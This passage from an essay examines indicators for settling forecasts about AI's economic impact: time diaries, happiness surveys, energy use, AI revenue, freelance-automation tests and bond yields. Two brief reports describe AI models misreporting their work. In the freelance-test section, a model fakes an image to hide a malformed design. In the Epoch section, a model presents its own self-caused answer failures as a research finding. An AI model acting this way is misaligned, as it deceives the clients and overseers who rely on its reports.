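Time diaries may not show whether people work less by choice or because they can't find jobs. Average working time could halve over ten years because families live comfortably on dividends from AI companies and choose to take most of the week off, or because firms have replaced half their staff, who now watch television and can't find other work. The diaries could be identical in both cases, and Jones and Klenow's welfare formula would add the same amount for leisure.

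There is evidence that technology can draw people away from work by making free time more attractive. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* estimates that better games and recreational computing have cut younger men's working hours by 2.2% since 2004, all else equal. It finds no such effect for older men. An AI that was very good company might do the same on a larger scale, even if it replaced no workers.

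Other data can help to separate the two cases:

| Evidence | If people chose leisure | If people lost work |
|---|---|---|
| Household income, including dividends and benefits | Steady or rising | Falling where hours fell |
| Part-time workers who want more hours | Few | Many |
| People without a job who want one | Few | Many |
| Reasons for not working | Retirement, study, family, enough money | Layoffs, no suitable jobs |

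BLS already collects much of this in its monthly household survey, which counts people who work part time because they can't get full-time hours, and people outside the labour force who want a job. The ATUS draws its respondents from households that have just finished that survey, so researchers can compare a person's diary with earlier answers about work and pay.

No single row is enough. A translator who used to earn $40 an hour might quit when competition from AI cuts the rate to $8. Asked whether she wants a job, she may say no, or even call herself retired, because she is thinking of the jobs on offer, but her lower income shows that something went wrong. A laid-off driver with a generous government payment is the opposite case, since his income may have risen although he badly wants to work. Interviewers could ask both of them whether they would work more at their old hourly pay, adjusted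 for inflation.

A forecast that people will choose more leisure could require that working hours fall by a third, that the median income of the people whose hours fell does not drop, and that the share of adults who want more work does not rise. Comparing incomes over time requires a price deflator, but deciding whether income fell takes less accuracy than measuring a growth rate. Even if all three conditions hold, people might be unhappy without a job, and detecting that would require a survey of life satisfaction.

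### Working hours as a test of transformation

Working hours are a much better test of forecasts that AI will replace human labour than of forecasts that it will make people rich. The main reason to doubt them as a general test is that living standards rose greatly in the twentieth century while 25- to 54-year-olds worked as much as before.

The same history makes a large fall in hours informative. In 2025, Americans aged 25 to 54 averaged about 4.7 hours of work a day, or 33 a week, including weekends and people without jobs. Nothing in the century that Ramey and Francis studied cut that group's hours permanently, so a lasting fall to half the 2025 level would be extraordinary, and far larger than the sampling error.

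The age limits matter because older people have much more free time. If 5% of people moved from the 35–44 group to the 65–74 group, average leisure would rise by nine minutes a day even if neither group's habits changed. The terms should also specify hours per person, not per worker. If AI put half the workforce out of a job and the rest kept the same schedules, hours per worker wouldn't change.

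Time diaries that record only the main activity may undercount work as AI agents spread. Someone who supervises a team of agents while cooking dinner is working, but the diary may show only the cooking. Measured working hours could then fall faster than actual hours.

Manipulating the ATUS would be very difficult. BLS picks the respondents at random, and one person who lied about an entire day would shift the national average by about 14 seconds. The greater risk is that the survey shrinks or ends. The Department of Labor requested $56 million less for BLS in 2026, a cut of 8%. The American Statistical Association's *FY26 Statistical Agency Budget Developments* (2025) quotes a plan to concentrate on principal economic indicators and on data that the law requires or uses, and the ATUS is not a principal indicator. The monthly household survey is safer but also under strain. BLS says the survey's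 sample is still 60,000 households, as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61% and fewer people respond. If the diaries stopped, the monthly survey's figures on hours and employment would be a sensible fallback for a bet that runs to 2043.

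## Surveys of life satisfaction

If working hours collapse, the simplest way to find out whether people are enjoying the free time is to ask them how satisfied they are with their lives. Their answers don't need adjusting for inflation, and they could reflect anything AI changes, such as access to free tutoring or the loss of a career. But Americans rated their lives about the same in the early 2000s as in 1959, although real income per person had almost tripled. Economists still disagree about whether Americans didn't become happier or did but judged their lives by a higher standard.

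### Ladders, satisfaction and yesterday's mood

The polling company Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and to say which step they are on. Hadley Cantril first used this question, now called the Cantril ladder, in the United States in 1959. Gallup has included it in its World Poll since 2005, interviewing about 1,000 people a year in most countries. The World Happiness Report, an annual publication from the University of Oxford, ranks countries by their average answer over three years.

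National surveys more often ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives, also from 0 to 10. The two questions are similar but not interchangeable. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) cites evidence that the ladder makes people think more about power and wealth, which could strengthen its link with GDP.

Gallup also asks about the previous day. According to *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, interviewers ask whether people smiled or laughed a lot, felt well rested or learned something interesting, and whether they felt worry, sadness, stress, anger or pain for much of the day. The World Happiness Report doesn't rank countries on these answers because they depend heavily on the day's events and differ less between countries. Even so, *Economic development and emotional well-being* finds that across 33 European countries, log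 GDP per person has a correlation of 0.85 with emotional well-being and 0.75 with life satisfaction.

### What a thousand interviews can detect

Individual Americans' ladder scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With n interviews, the standard error of the national average is

1.9 ÷ √n = 1.9 ÷ √1,000 = 0.06

This matches the US standard errors that Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, report for samples of about that size. A comparison of two years has sampling error in both, so the smallest change that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level is

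1.96 × √(0.06² + 0.06²) = 0.17

Even a true change of 0.17 would pass this test only about half the time. The true change would have to be about 0.24 to pass it four times out of five.

Pooling three years of interviews lowers the smallest statistically significant change to 0.10 points, as long as the two pools being compared don't overlap. But a pooled average takes longer to show the full change. If Americans' average jumped by 0.6 points in 2030 and stayed there, the three-year average would be 0.2 points above its earlier level in 2030, 0.4 above it in 2031 and 0.6 above it in 2032.

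Changing the survey can also shift the average by more than sampling error does. The US average rose from 6.67 in 2005 to 7.18 in 2006, but Prati and Senik, whose data switch from one Gallup survey to another between those years, warn against reading the rise as a real improvement.

### Does income raise the ladder?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, yet Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. One popular explanation was that extra money stops making people happier once they can meet their basic needs.

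Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tested that explanation on 155 countries and rejected it. Average ladder scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of GDP per person, so each doubling of income goes with about the same gain. When they let the slope change at $15,000 a year, it was steeper above that level, at 0.67 standard deviations per unit of log income compared with 0.25 below. They concluded that if satisfaction stops rising with income at some point, no country has reached it.

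A more recent analysis gives the slope in ladder points. *Easterlin paradox* (2026) uses five three-year periods between 2010 and 2024 in 156 countries and finds

ladder score = constant + 0.78 × ln(GDP per person)

A doubling of income is therefore associated with 0.78 × ln 2 = 0.54 more points, and a tenfold rise with 0.78 × ln 10 = 1.80 more. The American average is now about 6.8, so a tenfold rise would take it to 8.6, which is below the maximum of 10 but well above top-ranked Finland's 7.8. At this slope, the American average would reach 10 only when Americans were about 60 times richer.

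The same slope implies that a 15% rise in GDP per person, enough for MacAskill to win his bet, would add 0.11 points to life satisfaction. A thousand interviews a year couldn't reliably distinguish that from no change. Growth of 30% would add 0.20 points, which is barely enough to detect reliably with that many interviews.

Comparing countries doesn't show what happens when one country grows, which is still disputed. *Easterlin paradox* also compares each country with its own past and finds an even steeper slope of 1.34. It suggests that the steeper slope may come from recessions and recoveries, which move income and happiness together for a few years. O'Connor argues that such short-run swings are weak evidence of lasting gains. Nigeria's GDP per person, for example, more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

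O'Connor and Easterlin compare long-run trends in up to 123 countries. Their largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year would raise happiness by one point in about a century. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* reports a much smaller estimate from their life satisfaction data, equivalent to 0.1 points in a century. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2024), in *The Easterlin paradox at 50*, compare individuals instead and find that people with one unit more log income score 0.4 points higher on the ladder, other things equal.

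An extra point of growth for 100 years makes a country 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7 times as rich as it would have been, which is one unit of log income. The estimates can therefore go in one table:

| Evidence | Points per unit of log income | Income doubles | Income rises tenfold | US average after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trends, life satisfaction data | 0.1 | +0.07 | +0.2 | 7.0 |
| Individuals | 0.4 | +0.28 | +0.9 | 7.7 |
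| Differences between countries | 0.78 | +0.54 | +1.8 | 8.6 |
| Long-run trends, largest estimate | 1.0 | +0.69 | +2.3 | 9.1 |
| Short-run changes within countries | 1.34 | +0.93 | +3.1 | 9.9 |

O'Connor treats a gain of one point per century as negligible, yet it implies a steeper slope than the one found by comparing countries. The gain sounds small because economies ordinarily grow slowly. At 30% a year, an economy becomes 2.7 times as large in less than four years. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether there is a dependable effect than about how large it could be. O'Connor notes that the long-run relationship was statistically insignificant in both richer and poorer countries.

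Nobody has seen a country grow at 30% a year for long, so applying any of these slopes to explosive growth is a guess. According to *Easterlin paradox*, American ladder scores moved in the opposite direction to income between 2010 and 2024, as scores did in 41% of the 148 countries with enough data.

### When a 7 stops meaning 7

Flat scores in a growing economy have two main explanations. One is the hedonic treadmill, in which people's aspirations rise with their income, so they are no happier. The other is rescaling, in which people become happier but rate their lives more strictly because the best life they can imagine has also improved.

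Prati and Senik describe rescaling with a simple equation. Let h be a person's actual happiness, measured on the scale of some starting year. The reported score is

score = (h − k) ÷ d

where k is how far the bottom of the scale has risen and d is how much the scale has stretched. Suppose AI makes life 50% better, so that h rises from 7 to 10.5, and the best possible life also becomes 50% better, so that d = 1.5. People will still answer 7.

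To estimate d, Prati and Senik used a second question from old American surveys, which asked people where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. In 1959 the average score was 6.58. In 1964 people said they were at 6.81 and put themselves five years before at only 5.92. Some of that gap could be poor memory. Prati and Senik interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and found that they understated their earlier score by 0.12 on average. Allowing for that, and assuming that only the top of the scale moves, the stretch over the first five years is

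6.58 ÷ (5.92 + 0.12) = 1.09

so the 6.81 of 1964 would have been 7.42 on the 1959 scale. Linking such steps up to 2008 gives an average of 17.2, about two and a half times the starting level. If the whole scale moved up without stretching, happiness roughly doubled. Both results are close to the rise of a little over twofold since 1960 in lifetime utility inferred from the value of a statistical life (VSL), although that series is also shaky.

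The correction depends heavily on the assumption that people understate their past scores by the same amount after five years as after two weeks. To support this, Prati and Senik show that 557 people in Britain misremembered their income by about the same amount on average after one year as after two. But income is easier to recall than happiness, and people may like to believe that their lives are improving. By a rough calculation, if people understated their past score by 0.42 points instead of 0.12, the total stretch would fall from 2.4-fold to about 1.6-fold. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 points and still found that happiness rose.

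The treadmill explanation predicts the same answers, which is a harder problem. People asked how satisfied they were five years ago might recall how they lived then, judge it by today's aspirations and give it a low score, even if they were as happy then as they are now. Prati and Senik accept that no study has definitively separated the two explanations.

*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) tests whether the satisfaction scale has stretched without relying on people's memories. If each point on the scale comes to cover more satisfaction, the same event changes a person's score by fewer points. Harrison used about 650,000 observations from 1991 to 2022 to measure how much five life events, including unemployment and the death of a spouse, changed Germans' reported satisfaction from one year to the next. The average effect shrank by about 35%, which would happen if each point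 had come to cover roughly 50% more satisfaction (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5).

This only works if the events hurt or helped as much in 2022 as in 1991. Harrison adjusts for people's age and for how common each event is, since losing a job may carry less stigma when many neighbours are out of work. Other changes could still explain the result. A better safety net, for instance, would make unemployment less painful without changing how people use the scale. Harrison's method and the one used by Prati and Senik have different weaknesses but give results in the same direction, so some rescaling seems likely, though its size is very uncertain.

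Rescaling could also hide a disaster. Ukraine's average score was no lower in 2023 than in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but when Prati and Senik corrected for rescaling, they found a substantial fall. If the average can be no lower after a country is invaded, a stable score is poor evidence that AI has changed little.

### Separating AI from everything else

The latest national averages, which cover 2023 to 2025, show that many other things affect these scores. *What the happiest countries do differently* reports 7.8 for Finland and 6.8 for the United States. The United States ranked 23rd and the United Kingdom 29th, according to Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). Costa Rica ranked fourth, ahead of many richer countries.

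*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* found an average life satisfaction of 6.8 across 19 small communities, most with estimated cash incomes below $1,000 a year per person. This matches the American average in Gallup's survey, though partly by coincidence, because the two surveys asked different questions. Still, nobody could tell from a score of 6.8 whether an economy has smartphones or transformative AI.

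The biggest recent change in life satisfaction is among young people. Gallup (2026) reports that the scores of people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by 0.86 points between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. Based on how life satisfaction varies with income across countries, a fall that large corresponds to losing two-thirds of national income. Over the same period, young people became happier in 85 of 136 countries.

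The World Happiness Report (2026) is largely about social media. In 47 countries, students who use it for more than seven hours a day have much lower well-being than those who use it for less than an hour. Social media may not be the cause, since unhappy teenagers may go online more, and a difficult home or school could cause both. The report says that differences in social media use don't account for the large falls in English-speaking countries. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction between those with a high and a low sense of belonging at school is four times as large as the difference between those with low and high social media use.

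Chatbots raise the same difficulty. If people who talk to an AI every evening turn out to be lonelier than others, the AI may have displaced their friends, or they may have turned to it because they had few friends. Following the same people over time helps, but someone whose marriage is ending might become lonelier and start using a chatbot in the same month. The convincing test is to assign AI use at random. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to give up chatbots, as they have done with Facebook, and ask about loneliness afterwards. If each person were interviewed once, the study would need about 5,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 points on the ladder.

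Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only how people's own use of AI affects them. It would miss AI's effect on the country as a whole, which is most of what a forecast about transformation concerns. Someone paid to avoid chatbots for a month still lives in an economy where AI sets wages, designs drugs and keeps their friends company.

### What the ladder could settle

The case for using these surveys anyway is that they concern what people ultimately want from economic growth. The World Happiness Report treats the well-being of present and future generations as the ultimate good. It also lets people decide what counts, whereas the designers of a welfare index have to choose weights for health, income and leisure. If GDP doubled and people rated their lives no better, many would say that something had gone wrong, and a better deflator would not reveal it.

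Hulten and Nakamura take a middle position. They would publish a survey-based index of well-being in a supplementary account next to GDP, because the two measure different things. It makes sense to separate them in forecasts too. The ladder is a reasonable test of whether AI will make people's lives better, but a poor test of whether it will transform the economy, because a transformation could raise scores through better health or lower them through lost jobs. Easterlin thought that full employment and safety nets were what reliably raised happiness, so an AI boom with mass unemployment might well lower ladder scores while GDP soared.

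A bet on whether lives improve would need a large threshold, such as a one-point rise in the US three-year average, from 6.8 to Finland's 7.8. That is about ten times the smallest significant change and, judging by the slope between countries, corresponds to a 3.6-fold rise in income. Even if life had greatly improved, rescaling could keep the average below the threshold, so missing it would be much weaker evidence than reaching it.

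The question about five years ago partly avoids this problem. Both answers come from the same person on the same day, so both use today's standards. The gap between them measures a gain in happiness if rescaling is the right explanation, or how much better people find their present circumstances than their old ones if the treadmill is. Either would be useful to a forecaster. The gap was positive in every American survey from 1959 to 2008 that Prati and Senik found, and averaged 0.74 points, so a bet would have to require a much larger gap, such as two points.

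Gallup dropped that question from the World Poll in 2009 and brought it back only in 2023. The main ladder question has run since 2005 and is better established, but Gallup is a private company and could change how it conducts interviews. Question order also matters. In some rounds of the World Values Survey, interviewers asked about people's finances just before asking about their life satisfaction, and O'Connor says researchers have to adjust for this. A bet should therefore specify the survey, the question wording, the years to be averaged, and what happens if Gallup changes its method.

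A bettor would find it difficult to manipulate the result. About 33 out of 1,000 people would have to answer 10 instead of 7 to raise the US average for one year by 0.1, and the bettor wouldn't know whom Gallup was going to call. A government that wanted a better ranking might find it easier, since people who fear the authorities may not tell an interviewer that their lives are bad.

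## Physical, labour-market and financial indicators

Energy use, employment and company revenue can be measured with little or no use of a price index, and they don't depend on how strictly people judge their own lives. They show what has already happened, while a test of AI on freelance projects shows what AI can do, whether or not anybody uses it for paid work. Interest rates and share prices depend on what investors expect. A forecast about the economy of 2035 needs evidence from 2035, so a surge in share prices in 2030 shouldn't settle it, however well informed the buyers are.

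### Energy use

Trammell recommends tracking energy consumption to see how quickly people "spend the cosmic endowment", the finite supply of matter and energy within humanity's reach. Self-copying robots would need power whatever price index statisticians used for their output. He doesn't suggest energy as a measure of how well off people are.

Barnett's bet with Sanders uses primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature, before power stations lose some of it as heat. The world used about 600 exajoules in 2024. Consumption has grown by roughly 2% a year in recent decades, and by less than 6% even in the rebound of 2021. Barnett needs it to rise 30% above its previous peak, and to do so in one year if the peak was the year before. At 2% a year, a 30% rise takes 13 years.

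A 30% rise would be about 180 exajoules. The International Energy Agency put data centres' electricity use in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 exajoules. To account for the whole increase, data centres would have to use about 120 times that much extra electricity, or nearly 50 times as much if it came from gas plants that waste 60% of their fuel. A boom confined to software would therefore almost certainly miss the threshold. Reaching it would probably take machines that build power stations, mines and factories on a huge scale.

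A question writer has to define the peak carefully. Caplan quotes the bet as requiring 130% of the "previous yearly peak", which moves up as consumption grows. If a writer instead fixed the peak at the 2023 level, ordinary growth of 2% a year would resolve the question yes in about 2037, even if AI contributed nothing.

Efficiency can hide a transformation outside software too. Electric cars lower primary energy, since petrol engines waste most of their fuel.

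The accounting method matters too. Suppose a solar farm produces one unit of electricity. Under the physical content method, statisticians record one unit of primary energy. Under the substitution method they record about 2.5, the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. Once solar, wind and hydropower supply a fifth of the total on the first method, switching to the second raises the total to

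0.8 + (0.2 × 2.5) = 1.3

which is a 30% increase without a single new solar panel. The Energy Institute, which publishes a widely used annual review of world energy, switched in the opposite direction in 2025. A bet can avoid this problem by requiring both years' figures to come from the same edition of the same review.

Energy use does well on most of the five tests. It has plenty of range, because even at 30% growth a year, consumption would take over 30 years to match all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. National figures contain errors (in 2015 China revised its past coal use upward by as much as 17% for some years), but these are small next to a 30% jump in the world total. Nobody could produce such a jump to win a bet, since it would require burning an extra 180 exajoules. The weakness is validity, because energy use would show an industrial explosion but could miss almost everything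 else.

### What AI companies earn

AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total was already $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of unusually fast takeoff, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion.

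Todd's forecast may prove too high. His median for the leading companies' revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, and it hasn't. Since revenue beat the forecasts without those effects, higher-than-expected revenue is poor evidence of a transformation. The $100 billion equals only about 0.3% of US GDP, and the two companies sell worldwide.

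Revenue can also stall while benefits grow, because revenue is price times quantity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced better models at a lower price than the previous versions. In the earlier example, where the true price of AI services fell by 95% and people used ten times as much, the sellers' revenue would have halved. If a hospital downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may earn nothing.

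Adding up revenue across companies overstates the total, because what one company sells to another is counted again in the price of the buyer's product. A forecasting question should therefore name the companies and exclude their sales to each other.

"Annualised" revenue usually means the latest month's revenue times 12. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $5 billion in January to $15 billion in December, its annualised revenue in December is $180 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $120 billion. A company might also choose whether to report the full price of sales made through a cloud provider or only its own share. Audited full-year revenue would be harder to manipulate.

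A forecaster could use the ratio of that revenue to nominal GDP, which needs no deflator because both are in current dollars. At 5% of US GDP, AI revenue would be about 15 times July's total, which would be a major economic change. Revenue below 5% would be much weaker evidence against such a change, because AI might have become cheap. Spending on data centres is even less suitable as a measure, because companies build them based on the demand they hope for.

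### Hiring AI for freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, took a more direct approach and gave AI agents real freelance jobs. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the job site Upwork to supply samples of past work. From 550 projects they kept 240, including some from outside Upwork. Each has the client's brief, the needed files and a professional's finished work. The projects had taken a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with means of 28.9 hours and $633.

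The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers excluded physical work, jobs that involve dealing with people, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming because judges couldn't easily assess it on the evaluation website. The remaining projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and are far more varied than the coding and research tasks in most AI tests.

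Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and grade it as worse than a reasonable client would accept, acceptable and at least as good as the professional's, or better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in the top two grades. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but AI work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Judges agreed more than 94% of the time, though agreement is easier when nearly all the AI's work fails.

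| Date of result | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The share of the 240 projects that AI can complete to a standard a client would accept rose to 41.3% in 13 months. That is about 99 projects, up from six.

The rise may not have come entirely from better models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. This is a fair way to test what AI can do, but a bet on the rate needs to fix the budget, because otherwise a test with more resources could decide the bet without any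 improvement in AI.

The choice of judge matters even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. This judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human judges had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the real design was malformed. The automated judge still ranked the models well, so it could settle a bet on which model is best, but not one on whether any model passes 50%.

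Scores can change after they are published. In July, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Fable 5, but the score was later 15.8%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The two scores are consistent with 35 successes out of 218, then 38 out of 240 once the judges had assessed the rest. A question with a threshold of 16% would have resolved yes on the July score but no on the later one.

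The automation rate also isn't a share of hours or money. Mazeika and colleagues offer a second measure, "autoflation", which is the fall in the cost of completing the whole set of projects when each goes to the cheapest successful worker, human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − (Σ cheapest successful cost ÷ Σ human cost)

Suppose three projects cost $200, $200 and $1,600, and AI can do only the first two, for $20 each. The automation rate is 67%, but autoflation is only 18% (1 − $1,640 ÷ $2,000). In practice, though, the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer.

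The index is a good test of capability for now, but it will soon reach its ceiling because the rate is already 41% and can't exceed 100%. It covers 240 projects, so as an estimate for similar freelance work it has a sampling margin of about six points in either direction. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to make them hard to train on. A forecast about the economy also needs evidence of whether clients have replaced freelancers, which the index doesn't measure.

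### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI set a stricter standard by testing whether AI could replace its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements for a human employee, but the output for every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

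November's results were better, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, still found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

The same model can complete 41% of freelance projects and none of Epoch's tasks because both the tasks and the standards differ. A freelance project passes if a client would accept it, while Epoch's tasks require work that nobody has to fix. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1% of the time. If it meets each one 82% of the time, it meets all ten 14% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the example shows why automation could arrive suddenly after a long period of partial success.

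Epoch's average would make a poor resolution criterion because the set of tasks changes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task when Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If they keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average may never reach 100%, even after AI has taken over most of the original tasks. A bet would need to keep the original list. The average would also be easy to influence, since a few employees of one organisation write the tasks and mark the answers.

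### Jobs and labour's share of income

If AI replaces workers, employment should fall, and statisticians can measure employment by counting people, without a price deflator. In 2025 about 60% of Americans aged 16 or over had a job, as did about 80% of those aged 25 to 54. Labour's share of income doesn't need a deflator either, because it is a ratio of two sums in current dollars. Pay and benefits for employees make up roughly half of US gross domestic income (the total of wages, profits and other income from production), down from about 58% in 1970. Most of that fall happened before generative AI existed, so a further drop of a point or two would be weak evidence about AI.

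Economic theory gives no firm answer about what full automation would do to wages. Take the economy of ten tasks from Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of ½. Machines do nine tasks and people do the tenth. If workers earn what their labour adds to output, the results are:

| Output of each machine task | Output of the tenth task | Total output | Workers' total pay | Labour's share |
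|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, all by people | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 9 | 1, all by people | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 81 | 1, all by people | 0.90 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 81 | 81, of which people produce 1 | 8.10 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

As the machines improve, the one task they can't do, the tenth, becomes more valuable, and pay rises 81-fold. Once machines can do that task too, total output rises ninefold, but pay falls back to where it started. Someone who tracked labour's share only up to the third row would have concluded that AI was very good for workers.

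Under other assumptions, wages could fall below their starting level if people and machines competed for scarce land or energy, or keep rising if customers insisted on human nurses, actors or priests. A low labour share of income needn't mean poverty, because workers might own stakes in the machines or receive government payments.

A forecast that AI will replace most workers should use the employment rate, while a forecast that it will make them poor needs household income as well. The employment threshold has to be far below the rates seen in ordinary recessions. The US employment rate for 25- to 54-year-olds fell to about 70% in April 2020, then recovered. If it averaged below 50% for two years, a temporary shock would be a much less likely explanation. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, so a general move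 to a ten-hour week wouldn't lower the rate.

Labour's share of income is harder to define. When a consultant sets up a company and takes dividends instead of a salary, pay falls and profits rise, though the work is the same. Statisticians also have to divide the income of the self-employed between labour and capital. These choices could easily move the share by a few percentage points, but not from a half to a tenth. Both series come from large government programmes that a bettor could hardly influence.

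### What interest rates imply about expectations

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that bond markets would react long before any of these outcomes. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead by then. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to persuade anyone to lend.

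Suppose that doubling a person's spending halves the value to them of an extra dollar, and that they discount the future by 1% a year. Write c for their spending, adjusted for inflation, and E for an average over everything that might happen. The real rate r on a ten-year bond then satisfies

(1 + r)¹⁰ = 1.01¹⁰ ÷ E[c now ÷ c in ten years]

where the ratio counts as zero if the person has died. This gives:

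| What people expect over the ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth a year | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth a year, otherwise 2% | 4.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 4.1% |
| 50% chance of 30% growth a year, otherwise 2% | 9.5% |
| 30% growth a year for certain | 31.3% |

Even a modest chance of either extreme adds about a percentage point to the rate. But the second and third rows are almost identical, so the rate can't show whether investors expect abundance or catastrophe. The effect also shrinks over longer periods. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years adds only about 0.35 points to a 30-year rate.

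Share prices are harder to interpret than bonds, which is a good reason to prefer bonds as an indicator. Explosive growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and the gains might go to companies that don't yet exist.

In early 2023, 30-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds yielded about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether its effects were good or bad. By 2025 the yield was around 2.5%. Investors may have begun to take AI more seriously, but large government deficits and the Federal Reserve's reduced bond holdings could also explain the one-percentage-point rise. Nothing close to the last two rows of the table has happened.

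One objection is that investors may be wrong. Halperin and his co-authors reply that anyone who believes this can profit by borrowing cheaply now. The trade is less attractive than it sounds, because someone who borrows for 30 years has to keep up the payments until others change their minds, and winning after an explosion brings money when it matters least. Caplan made this last point about his bet with Barnett. They staked shares instead of cash because, if Barnett is right, $2,000 "will be a trivial sum in 2043".

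Real rates could instead fall as a transformation approaches if enough people fear losing their work. A programmer who thinks AI will make her unemployed has a reason to save more, even if she expects the economy as a whole to boom. New goods also weaken the signal. In the formula, an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer, but its value would fall less if AI kept inventing things worth buying.

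The Treasury adjusts payments on inflation-protected bonds using the consumer price index, so even these bonds' yields depend on how well that index measures inflation. If the index missed a fall in the price of AI services and overstated inflation by two percentage points a year, bondholders would receive two extra points of real return and would accept a yield about two points lower. The rise in yields that a forecaster expected might then never appear.

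Bond yields are otherwise convenient because markets update them every trading day and they have no practical ceiling. Moving them would be very expensive for a private bettor, though the Federal Reserve could do so by buying bonds. The data could be interrupted, since the Treasury stopped issuing 30-year bonds of this kind in 2001 and resumed only in 2010. Asking whether the yield will exceed 6% before 2035 would be a sensible way to settle a disagreement about what investors will come to believe.

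## Writing questions that still resolve if GDP fails

Forecasters can use bond yields to settle questions about what investors believe, and energy figures to settle questions about how much machinery is running, but neither shows whether people are better off. A forecaster who cares about all three needs several questions, a judge for unclear cases, and a way to pay a winner who may no longer need the money.

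### Which questions are worth asking

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and checked how each might resolve yes or no for the wrong reason.

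Eight superforecasters rated the questions at about a minute each, then spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They estimated how likely a yes was and what their extinction estimate would be after one. Write u for the current estimate, k for the chance of a yes, u₁ for the estimate after a yes and u₀ for the estimate after a no. The value of information is the average distance that the answer would move the estimate:

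value = k × D(u₁, u) + (1 − k) × D(u₀, u)

where D(a, b) = a ln(a ÷ b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

McCaslin and colleagues divided this by the value of learning for certain whether extinction would happen, which is −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u). The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that the question should remove.

One superforecaster put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. If that happened, this person's estimate of extinction would rise to 10%. The question's value is then 0.00198 out of a possible 0.0079, or 25%. A question about an unlikely event can therefore score well if the event would change the forecaster's estimate enough.

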